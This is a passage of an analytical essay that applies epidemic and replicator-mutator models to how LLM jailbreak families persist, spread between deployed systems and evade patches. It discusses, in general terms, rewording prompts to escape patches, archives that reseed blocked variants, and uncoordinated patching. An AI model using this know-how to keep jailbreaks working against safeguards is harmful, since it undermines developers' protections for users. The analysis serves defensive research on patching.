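*Phylodynamic theory of persistence, extinction and speciation of rapidly adapting pathogens*, by Yan, Neher and Shraiman (2019), describes a model designed for newcomers. It starts with a single host. A past infection with strain b multiplies the host's susceptibility to strain a by 1 − K(a, b), where K(a, b) is the cross-immunity between them, and several past infections multiply together. Yan and colleagues then average over the population, treating past infections as independent of one another. If each strain has infected only a small fraction of hosts, R(b), the average susceptibility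 to strain a is close to

S(a) = exp(−Σ K(a, b)R(b)),

where the sum runs over every past strain b. Cross-immunity shrinks with the number of mutations that separate two strains:

K(a, b) = exp(−distance/d)

The range d is the number of mutations at which protection falls to about 37% of its full strength. When d is large, immunity to one variant also protects against distantly related variants.

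Suppose R0 is 2 and the resident strain has reached its threshold, where S = 0.5 and each infection causes exactly one more. A mutant then appears that is one mutation further than the resident from every past strain. Every K in the sum shrinks by the same factor, exp(−1/d), so the mutant's susceptible fraction is 0.5 raised to the power exp(−1/d). Its reproduction number is R0 times that fraction.

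| Range of cross-immunity | Share of existing protection that still applies to the mutant | Hosts susceptible to the mutant | Mutant's reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (d is infinite) | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| d = 50 | 98% | 51% | 1.01 |
| d = 5 | 82% | 57% | 1.13 |
| d = 1 | 37% | 77% | 1.55 |

Under complete cross-immunity, the mutant does no better than the resident. As the cross-immunity range d shrinks, each step of escape gives the mutant a larger advantage. When d is large, this advantage is close to ln(R0)/d, so doubling d roughly halves it.

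A new strain with an advantage can still die out, because it starts with one infection, which may end before it causes another. If infections end at random times, as in the basic model, a strain with reproduction number R takes off from a single infection with probability 1 − 1/R. This probability is about 12% for d = 5 and 35% for d = 1.

For jailbreaks, R(b) would be the fraction of deployed systems patched against variant b. The exponential formula is then unreliable because it assumes that each R(b) is small. If every system had a perfect patch against b, the formula would still put the fraction of systems susceptible to b at 37%, when it should be zero. With only a few dozen systems, it's better to multiply the factors 1 − K(a, b) for each system separately.

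Even then, a modeler has to choose how patches combine. Under the multiplication rule, a second patch against an equally close relative would cut variant A's success in the invented example from 20% to about 7%. In the 1998 model, the second patch would have no further effect, so A would stay at 20%. Adams and Sasaki also count only the closest past infection, and note that both rules lead to similar steady states in studies of disease. The difference could matter more for jailbreaks, because a developer may apply dozens of patches to one system.

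### Extinction, replacement and splitting

Yan and colleagues leave births out of their model, so the pathogen can survive only if it keeps escaping immunity. Their phase diagram shows which of three outcomes to expect for the pathogen, given the size of the host population, the range of cross-immunity, and the benefit of an escape mutation relative to the rate at which such mutations arise.

One is extinction. A new pathogen spreads through a population with no immunity, and infections continue past the herd immunity threshold, leaving too few susceptible hosts to sustain the pathogen. It then dies out unless mutants that escape much of the immunity appear in time. Yan and colleagues give the example of Zika, which infected a large share of people in French Polynesia and the Americas within a few years and left them immune.

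A pathogen that gets through this stage may settle into continual replacement, which Yan and colleagues call the Red Queen state. The circulating strains are all closely related, so each wave of infection reduces the hosts available to all of them at about the same rate. The strains that best escape immunity grow fastest, and the descendants of one of them eventually replace the rest. H3N2 influenza behaves this way. It changes quickly but never becomes very diverse, and the viruses circulating at any one time usually share an ancestor from the previous three to five years.

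The remaining outcome is splitting, in which two lineages become so different that immunity to one hardly protects against the other, and they stop competing for hosts. Influenza B split into two lineages in the 1970s. In the simulations, the average number of infected hosts doubled after a split.

Continual replacement requires long-range cross-immunity, which keeps a pathogen from splitting into separate lineages. When two lineages compete, one is usually slightly behind in escaping immunity. If protection has a long range, the lagging lineage grows more slowly, produces fewer new mutations, and falls further behind until it dies out. If protection fades after a few mutations, immunity to one lineage soon stops protecting against the other, and both survive. In the simulations, a single lineage lasted a long time without splitting only if d was about ten times the number of mutations separating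 the leading strains from the average.

A large population is necessary because escape mutations arise at random in infected hosts. When infections are few, hosts may become immune to the current strains before the next escape mutant appears. The infection is also more likely to die out in the lull after a wave. However, very large populations and fast mutation make splitting more likely.

Even under good conditions, continual replacement is temporary. Yan and colleagues measure how long it lasts in units of the time back to the common ancestor of two current strains, about two to six years for influenza. With d = 50 and a moderate number of infections, a single lineage was unlikely to last more than 100 times that long before it died out or split.

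Yan and colleagues write that continual replacement "requires long-ranged cross-immunity and sufficiently large population sizes". This requirement applies only to the persistence of one narrow lineage. A pathogen that splits also persists, and it infects more hosts, so the requirement doesn't support the idea that cross-immunity explains persistence. Under continual replacement, the average number of infections falls with the square of d, the range of cross-immunity, so doubling d cuts infections to about a quarter.

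If jailbreaks behaved like H3N2, we would expect one style of prompt to dominate at a time and its descendants to replace it. The prompts people shared online in 2023 look more like splitting, since several large clusters were active at once. This evidence is only suggestive, because the clusters reflect wording rather than what each patch protected against. People also write new variants on purpose, so the supply of escape mutants doesn't depend on how many systems a jailbreak currently works on. Replicator equations and mutation networks can represent that supply more directly.

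### Mutants that spread too well

In a different model, a pathogen's chances are much worse. *Characterization of the Endemic Equilibrium and Response to Mutant Injection* (Aquino, Bolster and Nunes, 2014) starts with one founding strain at its long-run level, in a population where births slowly supply new susceptible hosts. It then introduces a single mutant that escapes part of the existing immunity and follows both strains.

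The mutant always spread at first. If R0 is 2 and infection with the founding strain has an 80% chance of making a host immune to the mutant, their formula gives the mutant an initial reproduction number of about 1.26. But even with 100 million hosts, extinction of both strains was the most common result. The mutant caused such a large epidemic that the founding strain ran out of hosts and disappeared. The mutant then died out too, because it had used up susceptible hosts far faster than births could replace them.

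Aquino and colleagues did find cases where the mutant replaced the founding strain or coexisted with it. This happened only when the mutant began with a very small advantage, as it does when R0 is close to 1 or cross-immunity is almost complete. In simulations that followed individual hosts, these mutants died out by chance before becoming established.

The result depends on the strong assumption that one matching antibody protects a host completely. Aquino and colleagues suggest that this assumption suits measles, which has remained a single type although it mutates about as fast as influenza in the laboratory. They suspect that influenza can diversify because some hosts have weaker protection. They also point out that some other models avoided extinction by bringing in infected hosts from outside, which is a simple form of linked populations, while others let the infected fraction fall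 to unrealistically low levels and then recover.

In Minayev and Ferguson's earlier equations, a strain could fall to a fraction of 10^−20, far less than one person in any real population, and later cause a new epidemic. In *Incorporating demographic stochasticity into multi-strain epidemic models* (2009), they removed strains that had dwindled to a single host and failed to spread, and most strains turned out to be short-lived. With a billion hosts and infections lasting about a week, 84% of strains disappeared within five years. The disease persisted because new mutants kept replacing those that disappeared.

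The conflict with Yan and colleagues is smaller than it seems. They study a pathogen that is already established, and they acknowledge that in an idealized model a pathogen survives its first epidemic only under a narrow range of conditions. They add that geography, differences between hosts and a supply of newborn hosts would all improve its chances.

This kind of extinction mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak doesn't use up susceptible systems, so even a very effective new variant can't leave an older one with nothing to attack. The new variant could still affect the older one indirectly, if it led a developer to release a broad patch that stopped both. A strain with no infected hosts is gone, but a prompt that nobody has used for a year can return as soon as a vulnerable system appears, provided someone has saved it.

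### What persistence needs besides cross-immunity

In all these models, cross-immunity reduces the number of infections. In the 1998 model with R0 = 2, four strains without cross-immunity spread independently and cause four times as many infections as one strain would alone. When strong cross-immunity leaves only a discordant pair, total infections fall by half.

The strains in the 1998 model last because newborn hosts keep arriving. Without births (μ = 0), the immune fractions zᵢ and wᵢ can only rise, so every strain eventually runs out of hosts to infect and dies out, whether cross-immunity is weak, strong or absent. Cross-immunity only affects what share of the newborn hosts each strain infects.

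Waning immunity can replenish the supply of susceptible hosts in place of births. In *A two-strain model of infectious disease spread with asymmetric temporary immunity periods*, Johnston, Pell and Rubel (2023) study an original strain and a newcomer in a population with no births, where recovered hosts become susceptible again after a time. Immunity to the newcomer gives some protection against the original, but not the reverse. The strains coexist only if each can spread on its own and can invade a population where the other is established.

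Suppose an original strain and a newcomer both have R0 = 2, and immunity lasts ten times as long as an infection. If infection with the newcomer gives 50% protection against the original, the original's reproduction number is about 1.45 once the newcomer is established, so the original survives. If protection is complete, that number falls to exactly 1 and the two strains cannot coexist. The disease persists in both cases because waning immunity keeps making hosts susceptible again, and cross-immunity only determines whether one strain or two remain.

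All three sources of persistence have counterparts among jailbreaks. Newly launched systems act like births. A release that loses some of its predecessor's protection, as Claude Fable 5.1 may have done, resembles waning immunity. Rewording a prompt to get around a patch is escape, the only one of the three that requires incomplete cross-immunity.

A family could therefore persist even if a patch against any one of its variants stopped all the others. If developers replaced each system after a year on average, every replacement started out unpatched, and developers took a month on average to patch it, then about one system in 13 would be vulnerable at any time to the whole family, including its oldest prompts.

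## Adding mutation: the replicator-mutator equation

Many of the models above fix the list of strains at the start, and the rest let new ones appear by chance. People who share jailbreaks copy one another's prompts and often change them, so a new variant usually descends from an existing one. The replicator-mutator equation describes copying with changes. It follows each variant's share of all the copies in circulation:

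dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼQⱼᵢ − φxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, and the shares add up to 1. The fitness fⱼ is the rate at which one copy of variant j produces new copies. For jailbreaks, fitness should rise with the attack success rate, because people have more reason to copy a prompt that works. Qⱼᵢ is the probability that a new copy made from variant j is variant i, so Qⱼⱼ is the probability of a faithful copy. For each j, the Qⱼᵢ add up to 1 over all i.

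The sum therefore counts all new copies of variant i, both faithful copies of i and altered copies of other variants. The last term contains the mean fitness, φ = Σⱼ fⱼxⱼ, the rate at which new copies of any kind appear. Subtracting φxᵢ keeps the shares adding up to 1.

*Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games* (Duong and Han, 2021) lists uses of the equation in population genetics, the evolution of language and cooperation, and behavior in social networks. If every copy is faithful, the equation reduces to the plain replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), in which variants fitter than average gain share and those less fit than average lose it. Fitness may be constant or depend on the current shares.

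With constant fitness, this is the equation the chemist Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971 for the first self-copying molecules. As *The quasispecies distribution* (2016) explains, a molecule's sequence determines how fast it replicates, and copying errors turn one sequence into another. Eigen found that the population can settle into a stable mixture in which the fittest sequence is rare and its mutants are common, as *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes. Eigen and Peter Schuster later called such a mixture a quasispecies.

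### A patched variant that stays in circulation

Suppose there are two variants and a developer has patched one of them. The unpatched variant has fitness 1 and the patched one 0.2. When people copy the unpatched variant, 5% of the copies turn into the patched one, perhaps because someone restores a familiar phrase that the patch detects. Nobody makes the opposite change. The equation for the unpatched variant's share, x₁, is then

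dx₁/dt = 0.95x₁ − φx₁

The share x₁ stops changing when φ = 0.95. Since the mean fitness is φ = x₁ + 0.2(1 − x₁), this happens at x₁ = 0.9375. The patched variant makes up the remaining 6.25%.

Without altered copies, the patched variant would disappear. In one unit of time, an unpatched copy produces one new copy on average, and the two variants start at equal shares. If all copying is faithful, the patched variant's share falls to 1.8% after five units and 0.03% after ten. With 5% altered copies, its share is still 8.1% after five units and levels off at 6.25%.

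The general formula for the patched variant's share is m/(1 − f), where m is the fraction of altered copies and f is the patched variant's fitness relative to the unpatched one. Even with a perfect patch (f = 0), the patched variant would have a 5% share. Mutation can therefore keep a blocked variant in circulation without any cross-immunity. Staying in circulation is a weaker form of persistence than continued success, however. If fitness is proportional to the attack success rate, the patched variant accounts for only 1.3% of successful attacks in the example.

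Adding cross-immunity to the example changes the shares little. If the patch also cuts the other variant's fitness from 1 to 0.6, mean fitness falls from 0.95 to 0.57, but the patched variant's share rises only from 6.25% to 7.5%. The share would also be 7.5% without cross-immunity if people altered 6% of copies instead of 5%. A researcher who knew only the shares couldn't tell these two explanations apart.

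### When copying becomes too unreliable

If people altered more of the copies, the unpatched variant's share would fall. The two variants would have equal shares at 40% altered copies, and the unpatched variant would disappear above 80%. At 80%, it produces faithful copies at a rate of only 0.2, no faster than the patched variant reproduces. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

Bull and colleagues show that the threshold is strict only if mutation runs one way. If some copies of the patched variant turn back into the unpatched one, the unpatched variant never vanishes. In the main example, letting 5% of the patched variant's copies turn back lowers its share only from 6.25% to about 6.2%.

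Eigen was interested in long sequences, where an error at any site can spoil the copy. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, simulate a case in which one sequence replicates ten times as fast as all the others. If the sequence has 100 sites, it loses its advantage once the error rate passes about 2.3% per site, because fewer than a tenth of its copies are then error-free. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, whether this threshold exists and where it lies depend on how fitness varies between sequences, and this standard single-peak case is unrealistic because it includes no lethal mutations.

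Jailbreaks are probably far from that threshold, since copying and pasting a prompt produces no errors. The threshold matters more when people adapt a prompt for their own purposes. A very effective variant that often breaks when people edit it can lose to a less effective one that usually still works after editing. For example, a variant with fitness 1 that loses half its copies to bad edits produces working copies at a rate of 0.5. A variant with fitness 0.6 that loses a tenth of its copies produces them at a rate of 0.54, so it eventually overtakes the first.

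Bull and colleagues describe the same effect in simulated organisms and RNA molecules, under the name "survival of the flattest". This effect could also explain why jailbreak families persist, without requiring cross-immunity. Role-play may last because many wordings of it work, while an adversarial suffix may fail after a small change.

### Shares and totals

The replicator-mutator equation tracks shares, so it can't show whether jailbreaking as a whole is growing or dying out. If copies of every variant fall out of use at the same rate δ, the shares don't change, but the total number of copies grows at the rate φ − δ.

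If δ is 0.5, the total number of copies in the example grows at a rate of 0.45. If the developer then releases a broad patch that cuts the fitness of both variants to a tenth, mean fitness falls to 0.095 and the total shrinks at a rate of 0.405, leaving less than 2% of the copies after ten time units. The patched variant keeps its 6.25% share throughout.

Bratus and colleagues note that multiplying every fitness by the same constant does not change the version of the equation with separate generations. In the continuous version used here, it changes only how fast the shares move. Bull and colleagues note that crossing an error threshold depends on relative rates of replication, while extinction depends on absolute rates. They argue that drugs can kill a virus by raising its mutation rate without pushing it over an error threshold.

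A family could therefore keep a steady share of jailbreaks posted online while successful attacks almost vanished. The JAILBREAKSOVERTIME timeline is an extreme case because its number of draws is fixed at ten a day. A model of persistence needs either a second equation for the total or success rates measured on each system.

### Deriving the equation from an epidemic

So far, the modeler has chosen the fitness values. In *Predicting N-Strain Coexistence from Co-colonization Interactions*, Madec and Gjini (2020) instead derive a replicator equation from an epidemic model, with fitness determined by how strains interact inside hosts.

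In their model, a host can carry up to two strains at once, and it becomes fully susceptible again when it clears them. All strains spread and clear at the same rates and differ only in how carrying one affects the chance of catching another. Carrying strain i multiplies a host's susceptibility to strain j by a factor Kᵢⱼ, so strain j infects the host less easily if Kᵢⱼ is below 1 and more easily if it is above 1.

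Madec and Gjini then assume that the strains are nearly identical, and write

Kᵢⱼ = k + εaᵢⱼ,

where k is a typical value, ε is a small number, and aᵢⱼ describes how each pair departs from k. If ε were zero, the strains would be interchangeable. The infected fraction of hosts would settle at 1 − 1/R0, and after a short adjustment each strain's share would stay wherever it happened to be.

When ε is small but not zero, the model has two speeds. The totals settle quickly, as before, and the small differences between strains then move the shares slowly. This separation lets Madec and Gjini replace 1 + N + N² equations for N strains with just N equations, one for each strain's share zᵢ:

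dzᵢ/dτ = Θzᵢ(Σⱼ λᵢⱼzⱼ − λ̄)

Here τ is slow time, equal to εt, and Θ sets the overall speed. The payoff λᵢⱼ is the pairwise invasion fitness, which is the growth rate of strain i when it is rare and strain j is established alone. The term λ̄ is the average payoff across all strains, weighted by their shares, and has the same role as φ. The payoffs come directly from the interaction factors:

λᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ − aⱼⱼ + ρ(aⱼᵢ − aᵢⱼ),

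where ρ is the ratio of hosts with one strain to hosts with two.

For two strains, the signs of λ₁₂ and λ₂₁ determine the outcome. If both are positive, each strain can invade the other and they coexist. If both are negative, whichever strain is established first keeps the other out. If only one is positive, the strain with the positive value replaces the other. For example, if carrying a strain cuts susceptibility to the same strain by 10% and has no effect on susceptibility to the other, both values are positive and the strains coexist. With more strains, even small differences can produce lasting cycles.

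Jailbreak researchers could, in principle, use pairwise experiments to predict what happens among many variants. They may also be able to estimate the pairwise interactions from observed shares, as *Inference of Pairwise Interactions from Strain Frequency Data Across Settings* does using the same reduction. *Derivation of a spatial replicator system with environmental heterogeneity* (2025) extends the approach to linked populations.

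However, the derivation assumes nearly equal strains, which fits jailbreaks poorly. A patch that cuts a variant's success from 100% to 20% makes it very different from its relatives. *Quasi-neutral Dynamics in a Coinfection System with N Strains* (Le, Gjini and Madec, 2021) lets strains differ in five ways, including how fast they spread and how long infections last, but each difference must still be small. A fivefold cut in transmission would be a deviation of −0.8, which is far too large. Neither version includes mutation, so a patched variant can't survive through altered copies of another variant.

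The interaction factor Kᵢⱼ is also a problem because it applies only while a host carries strain i. It describes how current infections hinder or help each other, not immunity that outlasts them. Since jailbreaks don't interfere with each other inside a model, every Kᵢⱼ would equal 1, and in the original version the strains' shares would never change. To represent cross-immunity between jailbreaks, the equations would have to include a record of past patches.

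### Strains on a mutation network

Williams and colleagues combine mutation and cross-immunity in one model. They place strains on a network in which a link joins two strains that are one mutation apart. The distance xᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between strains i and j, and it determines both how mutation gets from one to the other and how much immunity they share. With S, Iᵢ and Rᵢ as fractions of the hosts, the equations are:

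dS/dt = −βS Σᵢ Iᵢ + ω Σᵢ Rᵢ

dIᵢ/dt = βSIᵢ − γIᵢ + m Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(Iⱼ − Iᵢ) + βIᵢ Σⱼ (1 − exp(−xᵢⱼ/d))Rⱼ

dRᵢ/dt = γIᵢ − ωRᵢ − βRᵢ Σⱼ (1 − exp(−xᵢⱼ/d))Iⱼ

Hosts in Rᵢ have recovered from strain i and lose their immunity at rate ω. Infections mutate at rate m along each link, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a link joins strains i and j and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − exp(−xᵢⱼ/d) is the susceptibility that remains after infection with another strain. It rises with the distance xᵢⱼ, and d is the range of cross-immunity, as in the model by Yan and colleagues.

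Williams and colleagues gave 25 strains the same transmission and recovery rates and arranged them in a chain, a square lattice or a star. Any lasting difference between strains then had to come from their positions. Infections concentrated at the two ends of the chain and at the corners of the lattice. They did not concentrate in the star, where every outer strain connects to one central strain.

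The strains at the ends and corners do better because they have fewer close relatives, so cross-immunity against them is weakest. The simulations used d = 4. If a host's last infection was equally likely to be any of the other 24 strains in the chain, the host's average protection would be about 28% against the middle strain and 15% against a strain at the end. Longer-range cross-immunity strengthened the concentration in the chain and lattice and reduced the total number of infections.

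If jailbreaks followed this pattern, the unusual members of a family would outlast the typical ones. On GPT-3.5, prompts from small clusters did survive slightly better, but that may only reflect which prompts the developer noticed. Cluster sizes also don't show where each prompt sits in a mutation network.

The model also has two thresholds. The first is the usual one, R0 = 1. Just above it, the disease depends mostly on hosts who have lost their immunity. At a higher transmission rate, infected hosts start to infect large numbers of recovered hosts who are still immune to other strains. Williams and colleagues call this the immune invasion threshold and estimate it as

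β_I = γ Σᵢ [Iᵢ* / Σⱼ (1 − exp(−xᵢⱼ/d))Iⱼ*],

where Iᵢ* is the long-run level of strain i in a version of the model without loss of immunity.

The simplest case has two strains one mutation apart. They have equal levels by symmetry, and the formula reduces to 2γ/(1 − exp(−1/d)). The table gives the threshold as a value of R0.

| Range of cross-immunity, d | Protection against the neighboring strain | R0 at the immune invasion threshold |
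|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 78% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 21.0 |

When hosts lost immunity slowly, infections in simulations between the two thresholds swung widely before settling down. Outbreaks came in cycles on the star, while strains replaced one another in an almost random order on the lattice. On the chain, a disease that started at one end moved through each strain in turn and stabilized after the last. Some strains became so rare between outbreaks that they would have died out in a finite population, although mutation could have brought them back. When hosts lost immunity quickly, the higher threshold disappeared.

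These results depend on the assumption that only a host's latest infection affects its immunity. Williams and colleagues made this assumption to avoid tracking every combination of past infections. But patches usually accumulate, because a developer who blocks a new variant has no reason to unblock the old ones. A system with many patches could block variants at the ends of the chain as well as those in the middle, which would remove the advantage unusual variants have.

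### A mutation network of prompts

A researcher could build such a network for jailbreaks by treating each template as a point and linking two templates if people often rewrite one into the other. A more mechanical version could use the building blocks from FAR.AI's test of commercial safeguards and link any two variants that differ in one block. Either network would lack several features of biological mutation.

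Genetic mutations usually happen in small steps, but someone whose prompt fails can translate it or switch to a completely different approach in a single rewrite. If many such jumps are possible, the network of prompts has no real ends or corners. The number of rewrites between two prompts would also be a poor guide to whether one patch stops both, so a model would need separate measurements of how people move between prompts and how far patches protect.

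These two kinds of distance can differ in influenza. Taggi, Colaiori and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical correlations in the escape strategy of Influenza A virus*, cite evidence that large genetic changes can make no difference to immunity, while a few small ones make a large difference. In their model, strains are strings of zeros and ones, and immunity to one strain covers another unless they differ in two neighboring positions. In a string of ten positions, immunity therefore covers a strain with five changes if no two are adjacent, but not a strain with two adjacent changes. Similarly, replacing many words in a jailbreak might not get it past a patch, but changing the one feature that the patch detects would.

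People also rewrite prompts deliberately, usually because the old one failed. Bull and colleagues note that quasispecies models treat mutation as damage and leave out its role in finding better variants. A more specific problem is that the replicator-mutator equation produces altered copies in proportion to the original's fitness. If everyone used a blocked variant with zero fitness, the equation would produce no new variants, even though attackers would then have the most reason to create them.

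The Crow–Kimura model, which Bratus and colleagues describe alongside Eigen's, avoids this by separating mutation from copying:

dxᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − φ)xᵢ + Σⱼ (mⱼᵢxⱼ − mᵢⱼxᵢ)

Here mⱼᵢ is the rate at which people turn variant j into variant i, whether or not variant j works. A completely blocked variant can then give rise to an unblocked one, which takes over because it is fitter. This form suits deliberate rewriting better. A modeler could also let mⱼᵢ increase after a patch.

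AI systems may rewrite prompts in a narrower way than people do, though the closest evidence comes from computer programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to mutate short programs that move an agent around a grid. Each chain had 300 mutations, and the researchers accepted every valid result, so any tendency to repeat came from the rewriting itself. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from swapping small parts within the same few templates. A conventional method that replaced random parts of a program did not converge in a comparable way.

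Gurkan and colleagues also review research in which repeatedly paraphrased text often ended up alternating between two versions. If jailbreak rewriting works similarly, an AI system might produce thousands of wordings that belong to only a few types. A patch that detected those types could then block most of the wordings, and cross-immunity would be strong even though they looked diverse.

That inference is uncertain, because attackers keep only the variants that work, and this selection could push an AI system toward variants it would rarely write otherwise. Machine-written variants may also resemble one another but differ greatly from the human-written ones that developers have patched, which would fit the self-trained detector's poor results against automated methods. The network can also change as attackers learn what each new patch detects, and a fixed set of links leaves out this co-evolution.

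## Adding a network of models: persistence in linked populations

The models so far treat all hosts as one population. Users try jailbreaks on many separate systems, which developers patch at different times, so a variant that one company has blocked may still work on another company's product. If the first company later releases a version without that protection, users can bring the variant back. A family could therefore persist across the industry even if every developer eventually blocks it.

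### Local extinction and return

Measles persisted in this way. Grenfell and Harwood (1997), in *(Meta) population dynamics of infectious diseases*, examined weekly case reports from 60 towns and cities in England and Wales. Before mass vaccination began in about 1968, measles survived the lulls between epidemics only in cities of more than about 300,000 to 500,000 people. In smaller towns, each epidemic left too few susceptible children to keep the infection going. The disease then disappeared, and it could take hold again only when someone brought it in from elsewhere after enough new children had been born.

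Grenfell and Harwood connect this pattern with a model from ecology. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins described insect pests that die out in one field and recolonize it from another. If p is the fraction of sites that the species occupies, then

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Each occupied site sends out colonists at rate c, which is multiplied by 1 − p because only colonists that reach an empty site start a new population. The population at each occupied site dies out at rate e. Colonization and extinction balance when p = 1 − e/c, so the species persists only if c is larger than e.

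With illustrative values of c = 0.3 and e = 0.2 a month, a third of the sites are occupied at any given time in the long run, even though the species lasts only five months on average at any one site.

For jailbreaks, a site is a deployed system, and a family occupies it while people have at least one variant that works on it. The rate e is how fast developers block the family on a system, and c is how fast users who have a working variant on one system get the family working on others. The equation is the same as in the basic epidemic model without immunity, with R0 = c/e = 1.5. Grenfell and Harwood note that ecologists calculate the minimum habitat a species needs the same way epidemiologists calculate how many people to vaccinate. In this example, permanently protecting a third of the systems would eliminate the family from the rest.

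Levins's equation assumes that a site becomes available again as soon as the species disappears from it. That suits infections that leave no immunity, but not measles or a system with a lasting patch against the whole family. A family can return to a patched system only if the patch lapses or another variant evades it, and the equation does not distinguish between the two.

The equation also ignores chance, which matters when there are few systems. With ten systems and the same rates, a family that starts on three of them would die out after about 30 months on average, because developers would eventually happen to have it blocked on all of them at once. With 100 systems, it would typically last for thousands of months.

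However, published papers and old collections of prompts act as a source of colonists that never dies out. If this source reaches each empty site at rate a, the equation becomes

dp/dt = (cp + a)(1 − p) − ep

Suppose c is only 0.1 and e is still 0.2. The family would die out without the archive, but with a = 0.02 it settles at about 15% of systems. Ecologists call a source like the archive a mainland, and Grenfell and Harwood note that the large cities had roughly this role for measles. Unlike measles in a city, which vaccination can eliminate, the archive would remain a source because nobody can delete every copy of a prompt.

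### Why shared safety training cuts both ways

A disease dies out everywhere only if its local extinctions coincide. Suppose each of ten models has a 50% chance in any given month of having a patch that blocks the entire family, and the patch lasts only for that month. These numbers are also illustrative.

If the developers patch independently, all ten models have the patch at the same time in about one month in 1,000 (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). If one patch serves all ten, this happens in about half of months. The table also shows two intermediate cases, in which models in the same group share patches.

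| Groups that patch independently | Models in each group | Average time between months when all ten have the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 months |
| 5 | 2 | 32 months |
| 2 | 5 | 4 months |
| 1 | 10 | 2 months |

An average of five models are vulnerable in every row, so we could not distinguish these cases by surveying how many models a family works on. Cross-immunity is also complete in every row, because each patch blocks the whole family. Even so, the family can last for decades without rewording if models are patched independently.

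Shared training also makes a new variant more dangerous. Suppose a variant has a 20% chance of working on each of ten models. If the models' weaknesses are independent, it has an 89% chance of working on at least one model, but only about a one in ten million chance of working on all ten. If their weaknesses are identical, it has a 20% chance of working on all ten and an 80% chance of working on none. In both cases, it works on two models on average. Shared training therefore makes it easier for one good variant to spread a family across the models, although it also makes the family easier to eradicate with one good patch.

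Measles provides some evidence that timing matters. Before vaccination, epidemics in the large cities rose and fell together. After it began, about 60% of children were vaccinated and cases fell considerably, but the size a town needed to be to sustain measles stayed about the same. Grenfell and Harwood suggest that vaccination had put local epidemics out of step, which allowed towns to reinfect one another. They add that vaccinating in regular pulses might bring the epidemics back into step and make eradication easier. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be many developers releasing the same patch at the same time.

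Keeling, Bjørnstad and Grenfell (2004) explain in *Metapopulation Dynamics of Infectious Diseases* that travel between towns reintroduces a disease where it has died out, but also synchronizes local epidemics so that they decline together. In their simulations, as in those of Aleta and colleagues, the disease was most likely to persist at intermediate levels of travel.

For jailbreaks, these two effects have mostly separate causes. Users carry prompts between systems, while shared training and shared patches synchronize the systems' immunity. Measles epidemics synchronize because each one uses up susceptible hosts, but jailbreaks don't use up susceptible models. Faster copying should therefore help a jailbreak family persist without the synchronization that travel causes in measles. One exception is a prompt so widely shared that several developers notice it and patch it in the same week.

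Measles would be gone if it disappeared from every town at once, but a jailbreak family could return even if every developer blocked it in the same month, because attackers could reword their saved prompts. Whether it returned would depend on how broad the shared patch was, so cross-immunity matters most when patching is synchronized. How often developers share patches is a separate empirical question.

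### The replicator equation for linked populations

Levins's equation tracks only whether a family is present. To follow the mix of strains in each place, Madec and Gjini extended their replicator equation to N strains in P linked populations, in *Derivation of a spatial replicator system with environmental heterogeneity*. For the share zᵢₚ of strain i in local population p, the equation is

dzᵢₚ/dτ = Θₚzᵢₚ(Σⱼ λᵢⱼₚzⱼₚ − λ̄ₚ) + M Σₖ gₚₖ(zᵢₖ − zᵢₚ)

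The first part is the earlier equation, except that each population now has its own speed Θₚ and payoffs λᵢⱼₚ. The second part is migration, which pulls each population's shares toward those of the populations it exchanges hosts with. M is the overall migration rate.

The weight gₚₖ depends on how much traffic links populations p and k, and on how common infection is in each. If few hosts carry two strains, gₚₖ is proportional to the infected fraction in k divided by the infected fraction in p. For example, if half the hosts in k are infected but only a quarter of those in p, migration from k changes the mix of strains in p twice as fast as it would if infection were equally common in both.

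For five strains in ten populations, the method replaces 310 equations with 50. It requires the strains to be nearly equal and migration to be slow, at a rate comparable to the small differences between strains. It also leaves out mutation. Because it assumes that the infection could persist in every population without migration, it can't describe a strain that survives because migrants reintroduce the disease after it has died out locally.

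A simple case shows what migration does to local differences. Suppose strain 1 grows 1% a month faster than strain 2 in population A, while strain 2 grows 2% a month faster than strain 1 in population B. The two populations have equal levels of infection and exchange the same fraction of their hosts each month. The equation then gives these long-run shares:

| Hosts exchanged each month | Strain 1's share in A | Strain 1's share in B |
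|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% or more | 0% | 0% |

With slow migration, each strain dominates where it does best. Once the populations exchange 2% of their hosts a month, strain 1 disappears even from the population that favors it, because strain 2 has the larger advantage on average. So very little mixing can remove local differences between nearly equal strains.

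Buckee, Danon and Gupta (2007), in *Host community structure and the maintenance of pathogen diversity*, reached a similar conclusion about strains that differ in the immunity they produce. They simulated neighboring communities of hosts and found that far less contact was needed to erase the differences between the communities' strains than to merge the communities themselves. They warn that finding the same strains in two communities therefore doesn't show that their members mix a great deal. Likewise, users of two chatbots could share the same jailbreak prompts and still form largely separate communities.

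### What happens when prompts spread quickly

Someone with a working prompt can try it on another system within seconds. In 2023, prompts took a few weeks on average to reach prompt-sharing websites, but most models stay deployed for much longer than that, so slow migration is a poor assumption for jailbreaks.

Madec and Gjini note that very fast migration leads to a single system whose properties are averages over all the populations. For jailbreaks, this would mean one common pool of prompts that people try on every language model. A variant's success in that pool would depend on its average attack success rate across the models, weighted by how much people use each one.

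Suppose variant X works 10% of the time on each of ten systems, while variant Y works 90% of the time on one system and never on the others. If people use all ten equally, X has the higher average success rate, 10% against 9%. If the system vulnerable to Y gets a fifth of all use, Y's average rises to 18%, and people have more reason to copy Y. One popular system that has not patched a variant can therefore keep that variant in circulation across all the systems.

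Averaging applies to the prompts in circulation, but systems can still differ in which prompts work on them. Because prompts reach every system quickly, slow spread can't explain a lasting difference, which has to come from the models, their guard classifiers or their patches. Transfer tests can measure how much the models differ.

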